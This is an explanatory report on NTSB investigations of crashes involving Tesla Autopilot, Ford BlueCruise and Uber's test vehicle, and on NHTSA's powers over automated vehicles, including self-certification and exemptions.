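Tesla said that it had chosen to leave the investigation. In a statement on the night of 11 April, quoted in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018), it said that it had withdrawn "today" because its agreement with the NTSB stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot. It called a restriction lasting more than a year "unacceptable". The next day, Tesla said that it had withdrawn on Tuesday, 10 April. It also accused the NTSB of giving the media incomplete information while preventing Tesla from telling all the facts, and said that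 it would complain to Congress.

Sumwalt's account of the order of events is more convincing, because Tesla gave two different dates for its withdrawal. Tesla had a stronger case when it complained about the length of the restriction. Its customers were using Autopilot every day, and it could not publicly answer criticism of the system during an investigation that might last two years.

The rules still let Tesla share safety information with its own engineers and ask the investigator-in-charge to approve a factual release, including a notice to its customers. Tesla did not need to blame the dead driver to warn others. In its later probable cause determination, the Board cited Huang's distraction, but it also found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane. That finding supports the NTSB's case for keeping parties from offering their own explanations early.

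Tesla lost its place in the investigative groups, its early access to other parties' information, and a party's opportunity to check the draft factual reports and submit proposed findings. It remained a party to two other NTSB investigations in California, into a crash near Culver City and a battery fire near Lake Forest.

Removal did not excuse Tesla from supplying evidence. The NTSB said it expected the company to cooperate with future requests for data, according to ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety. It could have issued a subpoena if Tesla had refused. Tesla promised to keep providing technical assistance. The sanction therefore mainly took away Tesla's privileges, but it also meant that the NTSB could no longer direct Tesla's engineers as members of its team.

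The NTSB had used the sanction before. It removed the air traffic controllers' union from an investigation in 2009, and both the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from another in 2014, according to Automotive Fleet.

In Katy, Tesla again published crash data early, but Elluswamy posted the pedal data two days before the NTSB opened its investigation, so Tesla was not yet a party and had no agreement to break. The NTSB's preliminary findings later supported his account of the accelerator. Even when the data a company releases early is accurate, the company chooses what to include, and Elluswamy's post dealt with the driver's actions.

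### Can the NTSB rely on the company it is investigating?

Critics of the party system object that the NTSB depends on the manufacturer for technical help, even though the manufacturer has a great deal to lose. The manufacturer knows what each signal in a car's log means and which records exist, so it could mislead investigators by failing to mention a record they did not know to request.

While investigating the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, the NTSB asked Boeing about the risk of fuel vapour igniting in the aircraft's centre tank. Boeing said it had no studies proving or disproving the theory. It later emerged that the company had studied the matter on military versions of the same aircraft and had not given the NTSB the study.

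The NTSB replies that the parties to an investigation have knowledge it cannot get as quickly or completely elsewhere, and that it limits their role. The parties help establish facts, while NTSB staff run the groups, control any testing and analyse the evidence. Several parties may also work in the same group, so one can challenge another's account.

A manufacturer can propose a probable cause, but its engineers do not help draft the report or vote on it. After the Boeing episode, the NTSB commissioned a review from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND concluded in 2000 that the party system was a key component of the agency's investigations and that parties were uniquely able to supply essential information about design and operations.

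The facts support this reply less well, especially in highway cases. In the UPS investigation, the airline and its pilots' union had different interests, and both understood the aircraft. In the Katy investigation, the only party besides Tesla is the sheriff's office. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB named Ford and the city's police as parties. Police can document a crash scene, but they are unlikely to notice if a manufacturer misreads its own software log.

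Independent evidence can partly make up for this weakness. Security footage can confirm a car's speed and path, and investigators can test a similar car themselves, as they did with Ford's driver-monitoring camera. The NTSB's 2024 power over data also helps. These checks are less useful for determining what the software detected and why it responded as it did. The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's help with those questions, so it would benefit from more software specialists of its own or outside experts with no stake in the result.

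### How long investigations take

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, depending on how complex the accident is and how busy its investigators are. The table shows how long several investigations took, from the accident to the Board's vote.

| Accident | Date | Board vote | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and army helicopter, Washington | 29 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 12 months |
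| Tesla with Autopilot, Williston | 7 May 2016 | 12 September 2017 | 16 months |
| Tesla with Autopilot, Mountain View | 23 March 2018 | 25 February 2020 | 23 months |
| Ford with BlueCruise, Philadelphia | 3 March 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 25 months |
| Ford with BlueCruise, San Antonio | 24 February 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 25 months |

The NTSB can finish a complex investigation in a year when it makes the case a priority, as it did with the Washington collision. Investigators had said they would try to finish by the first anniversary, according to The Air Current (2026), an aviation news service. The Ford investigations involved far fewer deaths and took more than twice as long.

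The NTSB can complete an investigation before a related criminal case is resolved. Prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending with no trial date when the NTSB finished its work, according to Newsday.

Congress has set no fixed deadline for the final report. If the report takes more than two years, section 1131(f) of the U.S. Code requires the Board to explain the delay to Congress. The two years run from the date of the accident, even if the NTSB opens its investigation later. For the Katy crash, that duty would begin after 19 June 2028.

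## What has the NTSB found in crashes involving automation?

In most of the crashes the NTSB has investigated in which driving automation was in use, neither the software nor the person who was supposed to be watching responded to a hazard. The Board has generally included both failures in its probable cause, often along with a design that let the person stop watching. The main completed cases are four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, two of Fords on BlueCruise, and two of vehicles with an ADS still in development. By contrast, the NTSB attributed the 2021 crash in Spring, Texas, to speed and a driver impaired by alcohol.

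### A truck across the road: Williston and Delray Beach

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck near Williston, Florida. The truck was turning left across the Tesla's side of the highway, and the Tesla was traveling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed its driver, a 40-year-old man. The weather was clear, and each driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

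The Tesla's driver last used the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph. After that, neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck. The car's data contained no sign that it had identified the truck. Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency brakes to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane, which was normal at the time. When NHTSA asked about a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, none said it had designed emergency brakes for crossing traffic.

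Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring the force he applied to the steering wheel. He used the system for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and it detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The longest it went without detecting them was nearly six minutes. The car seven times displayed a message to hold the wheel, and six of those times it also sounded a chime, but it never reached the second, louder chime. A touch on the wheel restarted the sequence of warnings.

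Those 25 seconds do not show how long the driver spent watching the road. A person can watch the road with both hands off the wheel, or hold the wheel while looking elsewhere, which is why the NTSB called steering force a poor substitute for measuring attention. Investigators never found out why the driver was inattentive. They had no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but their examination of two devices was inconclusive because of crash damage.

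The driver was also using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual said that the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps. The road at Williston had junctions and private driveways, and earlier in the trip he had used an undivided two-lane road. Tesla built some limits into the software, such as requiring a fastened seat belt, but drivers could use Autopilot on any road where the car could detect lane markings.

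Tesla could have done more, because the car already distinguished between types of road. It let the driver exceed the speed limit by no more than 5 mph on the two-lane road, but would have allowed up to 90 mph on the divided highway, which Tesla's software classed as "preferred". The NTSB concluded that such systems could already determine whether a route suited them.

The Board determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The truck driver's blood contained the active ingredient of cannabis, but investigators could not tell whether it had impaired him.

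NHTSA had closed its own investigation eight months earlier without finding a defect in the design or performance of Autopilot. It was looking for a safety defect and compared Tesla's emergency braking with that of other manufacturers, while the NTSB was looking for anything that had contributed to the crash. Even so, their conclusions are hard to reconcile, because the NTSB found that a design in which NHTSA saw no defect had contributed to a death.

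In September 2016, Tesla shortened some of the intervals before a warning. It also made the steering function unavailable after three separate warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic.

In a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing truck at about 69 mph, killing the car's driver. The NTSB again attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. This time it also found that two other failures contributed: Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions, and NHTSA did not develop a way to check such safeguards.

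### Steering towards a barrier: Mountain View

In the Mountain View crash, Autopilot created the danger by steering the car out of its lane. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was travelling in the second lane from the left on US Highway 101 in California, approaching a left-hand exit. A paved wedge called a gore area separates the exit from the main road and ends at a concrete barrier.

Eight seconds before the crash, Huang's Model X was following another vehicle at about 65 mph. A second later, it began to steer left, towards the gore area. By four seconds before the crash, it was no longer following the other vehicle. Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, so with nothing detected ahead, the car accelerated from 62 mph to about 71 mph. Neither he nor the car braked before it hit the barrier.

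In its final report, adopted in February 2020, the NTSB attributed the car's steering out of its lane to limitations in the software that processed its camera images. The car gave no alert as this happened. Tesla had not designed the collision warning or emergency brakes to detect the crash attenuator, the energy-absorbing device in front of the barrier, and neither system activated.

Phone records showed that a game was active on Huang's phone during the drive, but the car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. It did not detect them in the final six. This is stronger evidence against the steering-wheel check than the 25 seconds at Williston. Tesla could have addressed the Williston finding by warning drivers sooner, but even with a shorter timer, the car would still have counted Huang as engaged for much of his last minute.

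The Board determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore area because of the system's limitations, and Huang failing to respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his engagement contributed to the crash. Huang's family said he had complained that the car had veered towards the same barrier before, so he may have known about the danger there and still stopped watching.

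Another car had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier, and the state had not repaired it. The Board found that this made his injuries worse, and it blamed the California highway patrol for failing to report the damage and the state transportation department for slow repairs.

### A pedestrian the software did not recognise: Tempe

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved an ADS that Uber was developing, with a paid operator in the driver's seat. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle had been travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, and had slowed to 39 mph when it hit her.

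The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data and found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, detected by radar | Not in the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, detected by lidar (a laser sensor) | Stationary, not in the path |
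| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the path, so the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path, with no room left to steer around it |
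| 0.2 | Bicycle | The vehicle sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator took the steering wheel |

Whenever Uber's software changed its label for Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement. She was walking steadily towards the Volvo's lane, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Uber had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

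In Tempe, Uber's software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming. Engineers had added a one-second delay before any hard braking or swerving so that the system could confirm the danger and the operator could take over. They were worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. The delay left 0.2 seconds before impact. The software would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without using full braking to reduce the force of the impact.

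Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its ADS was driving, partly because the two systems could have sent conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, placed near the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to brake 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

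The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. The company had cameras inside its vehicles but rarely checked the recordings. The Board found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to prevent complacency, and it traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's impairment by drugs and her crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

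Insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department also contributed to the crash. The state let Uber test on public roads without requiring a plan for managing the risks of a crash or an inattentive operator. The NTSB has since concluded from cases like this one that the danger posed by an unfinished system's limitations depends on the backup measures its developer puts in place.

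The other test vehicle was a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas. A reversing truck hit it at low speed on 8 November 2017, its first day of public service. The shuttle had stopped, but its attendant could not quickly move it out of the way because the manual controller was in a storage compartment. The Board attributed the collision to the truck driver, who expected the shuttle to stop farther away, and found that the attendant's inability to take manual control contributed.

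### Why the Fords did not brake for stopped vehicles

Driving systems have difficulty with vehicles stopped in a traffic lane. On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, at about 31 mph after the vehicle ahead changed lanes and the Tesla accelerated. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it contrary to Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

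Six years later, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles. The first was travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio on 24 February 2024, and the second at 72.4 mph in Philadelphia on 3 March. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

Both cars were traveling above 65 mph. Above that speed, their cruise control was designed not to slow for vehicles it had never detected moving. The limit reflects a weakness of radar, which measures the speed of moving objects well but also picks up fixed ones. A faster car must identify an obstacle from farther away to stop in time, and Ford told the NTSB that the system is more likely to select the wrong object at long range.

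Emergency braking had no such speed limit, but Ford also had to guard it against false alarms. Braking required the camera and radar together to reach the highest confidence level, five on a scale of zero to five. In Philadelphia, the level stayed at zero. The system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably by radar alone, and the camera never identified a threat. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded such details failed to save them.

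Safety ratings had not revealed this weakness. The Mach-E did well in the tests used at the time, but NHTSA and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested emergency braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tested it at up to about 50 mph.

The new federal standard for automatic emergency braking goes further, requiring most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 mph and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the crash. To illustrate the possible benefit, the NTSB assumed that the San Antonio car had started braking 146 feet from the other car, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It would then have hit the other car at about 39 mph instead of 74 mph, and the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury would have fallen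 from 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But the standard does not specify how early a car must brake at 74 mph, so the actual benefit could be much smaller.

### San Antonio: a glance that reset the timer

The Ford driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station when he hit a Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10. It was 9:48 p.m., traffic was light, and streetlights lit the road. He had a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had noticed the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

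The car had alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. These glances at the road add up to one second, but one passage of the NTSB report puts his total time looking ahead at no more than 0.4 seconds.

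Ford's monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. Looking ahead for 0.2 seconds normally restarted its five-second count, so a driver could spend most of the time looking at the screen without another alert. The NTSB estimated that this driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP's stricter standard requires a system to detect when a driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only if the driver looks back at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit before he reached the Honda.

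A glance of 0.2 seconds may also be too short to recognise a danger the driver does not expect. The NTSB cited laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. A stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is at least as unexpected as those hazards were.

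The Board found that the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and that this stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the Texas legal limit. Investigators could not establish why he had stopped, but the Board said his impairment might have been the reason.

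There is good evidence that the navigation display distracted the driver, since the car recorded his glances and he admitted that he might have looked at the screen. This does not rule out another distraction. He had a second phone, linked to an internet calling service owned by Google. The NTSB sent several subpoena requests for its records, but Google had supplied none by the time of the final report.

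### Philadelphia: alcohol, a phone and speed

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone on Interstate 95, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

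The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been drinking. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test of her blood serum about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania's legal limit is 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which might have worsened her impairment, but the laboratory result was hard to interpret because nobody had recorded when the blood sample was taken.

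Ford's camera classified the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. Investigators suspected it was a phone, so they put another driver in the same position in a similar Ford and asked him to look at a phone there. The car consistently classified him as looking at the windshield, because the camera could not detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

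The test shows that the driver could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but not that she did. Her records showed no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never obtained the phone to check for other activity, so the Board described phone use as likely.

The bend in the road allowed the driver a view of at least 524 feet, which gave her about five seconds to react at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked part of that view before it swerved around the stopped cars. Ford's system saved data from only the last two seconds before impact, so investigators could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes.

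BlueCruise did not require the driver to keep to the speed limit. The car had an optional feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit but lets the driver choose a speed up to 20 mph above it. The car did not record whether the feature was on, but the NTSB inferred that it was off because 72 mph was more than 20 mph above the work-zone limit of 45 mph. This inference assumes that the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still showed a limit of 55 mph, which would have permitted 75 mph. Either way, Ford's design allowed hands-free driving at more than 70 mph through the work zone.

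The Board found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, which it linked to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It also found that the driver's speed contributed to the crash, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed feature with BlueCruise, which had permitted excessive speed.

The evidence does not show how much each factor contributed to the crash. A driver with that much alcohol in her blood, travelling at 72 mph, could have hit the Elantra without BlueCruise. But BlueCruise made it easier for her to keep driving that way, because it maintained her speed and kept the car in its lane while its camera classified her as attentive.

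### The open Waymo investigations

The NTSB has not yet completed an investigation involving a commercial robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. At least two investigations of Waymo vehicles remain open, one into vehicles that passed stopped school buses in Austin and one into a collision with a child in Santa Monica. Both began in early 2026, so on the NTSB's usual schedule the final reports should appear between early 2027 and early 2028.

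As in Tempe, the Austin investigation raises the question of how far a developer may depend on a person to correct its software. The Board will have to consider both why Waymo's remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus and why the car needed remote help. In 2020, before Waymo's violations began, the NTSB asked NHTSA to examine how companies testing automated vehicles planned for school buses. The Board still classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable in April 2026.

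### The recurring pattern

In the Level 2 cases, manufacturers monitored drivers through signals that were easier to detect than attention itself. In the Williston and Mountain View crashes, Tesla's system measured force on the steering wheel. Ford's system used a camera to track the driver's eyes, which the NTSB acknowledged was an improvement. But one Ford driver satisfied it with brief glances at the road, and the other probably did so by holding a phone in line with the road. Eye tracking makes inattention harder to hide, but it cannot establish whether a driver has understood what is ahead.

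The Level 2 cars also hit similar kinds of hazards, namely crossing trucks, stationary vehicles and a barrier. Cruise control and emergency brakes of that period handled these less well than vehicles moving ahead in the same lane. A driver might go months without meeting one of these hazards. The NTSB argues that drivers learn from this experience to trust the system in conditions such as a straight, quiet road, so they may have stopped watching by the time it fails.

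Attentive drivers usually brake in time, so inattentive drivers are bound to be common in serious crashes. The NTSB's cases therefore cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. Cicchino (2024), in an IIHS study that the NTSB cites, compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The study covered model years up to 2019, so it provides little evidence about newer systems.

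### Were the drivers responsible?

Manufacturers reply that the driver was responsible and had been warned, and the record supports both points. Tesla told owners in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and the ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings. Ford told BlueCruise users that they were responsible for watching the road. The Williston driver received seven visual warnings on his last trip, and each Ford driver received an alert in the 30 seconds before the crash. The Board has included the driver's inattention or distraction in the probable cause of every Level 2 crash described here.

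The NTSB holds that people are poor at supervising an automated system that rarely needs them, so a warning in a manual cannot make a design safe. The Board can find both that the driver failed and that the design contributed to the crash. After the Ford investigations, Homendy said that manufacturers and regulators must ensure these systems are "designed, monitored and implemented" to keep all road users safe (NTSB, 2026).

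The manufacturers' argument is strongest for Philadelphia, where the driver was drunk and speeding. It is weaker where a manufacturer could have prevented a misuse it had foreseen. Tesla warned drivers not to use Autopilot on unsuitable roads but let them do so, whereas Ford confined hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways. Ford did let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither driver in these crashes had done so.

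The San Antonio crash is the hardest to reconcile with an approach that relies on warnings. The NTSB found that the driver was sober and understood how BlueCruise worked. The car alerted him eight seconds before the crash, and he looked up. He then looked back at the screen, and the car did not alert him again before it hit the Honda.

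## What powers does NHTSA hold over automated driving?

NHTSA can write binding standards for new vehicles, demand information from manufacturers, seek fines and compel recalls. These powers come from chapter 301 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which originated in a 1966 vehicle safety law. NHTSA has no standard for how well software must drive.

### Standards and self-certification

Every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". NHTSA therefore has to write tests that give the same result in different laboratories. Such tests suit stopping distance but not judgement in traffic, because a driver meets far more situations than a test can include, and a company could tune its software to the few it does include.

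Under self-certification, NHTSA buys and tests a sample of vehicles only after they go on sale. The ban on non-compliant vehicles also covers vehicles that a company puts into commercial use itself, so a robotaxi operator cannot avoid the standards by keeping its cars instead of selling them.

Waymo's fifth-generation taxis have raised few questions of this kind because they are converted Jaguars that keep their steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, so they can meet standards written for human drivers. No federal standard applied to the software that replaces the driver.

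NHTSA has taken an early step towards a safety standard for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). The White House budget office (OMB) lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would ask the public how to assess these vehicles' safety. NHTSA expects eventually to choose driving skills, which it calls "behavioral competencies", and test them objectively and repeatably. A request for comment normally comes before a formal proposal, and the proposal before a binding rule, so a standard is probably years away. The administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

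### The Cybercab and the missing controls

A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals conflicts with standards that assume a human driver. The main braking standard for cars, for instance, requires brakes that the driver works with a foot control. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, wait for NHTSA to change the standard, or argue that the standard does not apply to its vehicle.

Tesla certified that the Cybercab met all applicable standards and began carrying passengers in it on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the vehicles as having no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. The agency said it would examine how far Tesla's certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

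The manufacturer first decides which standards are "applicable". If Tesla is right, it can build as many Cybercabs as it likes without seeking permission. If NHTSA disagrees, it can treat the cars as non-compliant, which would oblige Tesla to recall them and could expose it to fines. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that NHTSA supported automated vehicles but had to ensure that companies followed the law, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

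Tesla has since answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but the public version of its answer contains no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA can read the confidential version, but outsiders cannot yet judge Tesla's reasoning, even though other manufacturers might adopt the same argument.

NHTSA has had a similar dispute with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox certified a vehicle without manual controls in 2022, and NHTSA began examining that certification in 2023. The inquiry ended in August 2025, when NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and Zoox agreed to remove its statements that the vehicle complied. Zoox still needed another exemption to run a commercial service.

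### Exemptions and their limits

NHTSA grants temporary exemptions under 49 CFR Part 555. The applicant must show that an exemption is in the public interest and fits one of four grounds, each with limits that Congress set.

| Ground | Limit on size | Longest period before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Complying would cause substantial economic hardship | The manufacturer built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year of production | 3 years |
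| The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires | 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12 months | 2 years |
| The exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |
| The vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that complies | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |

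The delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020. It covered up to 5,000 small, driverless delivery vehicles over two years. General Motors requested an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, but withdrew its petition in 2024 after it stopped developing the vehicle.

Zoox petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and won approval in July 2026, two months before Tesla launched the Cybercab without requesting one, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. This difference gives companies an awkward incentive to self-certify. An exemption brings legal certainty but is capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, which is small beside the 20,000 taxis Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027. Self-certification has no cap, but it leaves a company exposed if NHTSA rejects its interpretation of the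 rules.

NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, such as reporting duties. These conditions give it some influence over the driving software in an exempted vehicle, which it lacks over the software in a vehicle that keeps its steering wheel. This difference has little to do with risk, since the same software might drive both vehicles.

### The federal framework at the end of 2026

In April 2025, the Department of Transportation announced an automated vehicle framework intended to keep existing operations safe, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and help companies deploy vehicles commercially. The department also extended an exemption programme for research and demonstrations to American-built vehicles; it had previously covered only imported ones. Two months later, NHTSA promised to decide Part 555 petitions within months instead of years.

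The department has since concentrated on standards that hinder driverless vehicles. By September 2026, NHTSA had begun eight rulemakings in a year, including work on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. Xinhua reported that the existing standards stay in force until NHTSA finishes this work.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built exclusively for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). Cars that a person can also drive would still need a pedal. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the proposal as part of the administration's wider effort to ease regulation and speed up self-driving development.

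In October, NHTSA proposed further equipment rules, including rules on cyan lights, for vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) argued that the changes particularly suited Tesla. They could also help Zoox, since its vehicle has no steering wheel either.

These proposals mostly address what equipment a driverless vehicle must carry. Removing a pedal that no one will press does not necessarily make a vehicle less safe, provided that it still stops as well as before. But the proposals would let manufacturers build more driverless vehicles well before NHTSA has a test for how the vehicles drive.

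### What counts as a safety defect

NHTSA can act against a vehicle that meets every standard if the vehicle has a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety. Congress did not say how many failures make a defect. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. It said that "significant" depends on the circumstances, including how severe the consequences are, and that the government does not have to identify the engineering cause.

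The same decision covers failures caused by an owner's misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. This matters for Level 2 systems because Tesla and Ford warn drivers to keep watching the road. Such a warning helps the manufacturer's case but does not settle whether the system is defective. In 2016 guidance, NHTSA said that its defect powers extend to driving software and that manufacturers should plan for foreseeable driver inattention.

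The test is simpler for an ADS in one respect, because nobody in the vehicle is supposed to catch its mistakes and so the company cannot blame an inattentive driver. NHTSA still has to decide how many mistakes make a risk unreasonable, and human drivers are an obvious comparison. Waymo looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding to recall its software in December 2025.

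### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation conducts several kinds of inquiry, using owners' complaints, manufacturers' reports, news reports and the crash reports required by the Standing General Order.

| Inquiry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Defect petition | To decide whether a request from the public justifies an investigation |
| Preliminary evaluation | To find out how widespread and serious an alleged defect is |
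| Engineering analysis | To examine the alleged defect in more depth and decide whether to seek a recall |
| Recall query | To assess whether an earlier recall covered the right vehicles and fixed them |
| Audit query | To check compliance with a legal duty, such as certification |

A petition to NHTSA can rest on very little evidence. On 23 September 2026, the agency received a petition, supported by three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. It opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles on 9 October. NHTSA listed four incidents and no crashes in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), and said it would decide whether to grant the petition.

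NHTSA can also close an investigation without a recall. In July 2026, it closed a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The inquiry had lasted more than four years without moving past its first stage.

Specialists in NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations programme examine individual crashes in detail, inspecting the vehicles and collecting their data. By 2023, the programme had opened more than 40 cases involving Teslas in which investigators suspected a driver-assistance system was in use. These cases can supply evidence for a defect inquiry, but one crash is rarely enough to show whether a whole model is defective.

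When NHTSA concludes that a vehicle is defective, it usually asks the manufacturer to recall it. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can publish an initial decision, hear from the company and the public, and then order a recall. The company can still refuse, in which case the government must prove the defect in court. In the 1980s, the government sued General Motors, alleging that the rear brakes on its X-cars locked too early, and lost both at trial and on appeal.

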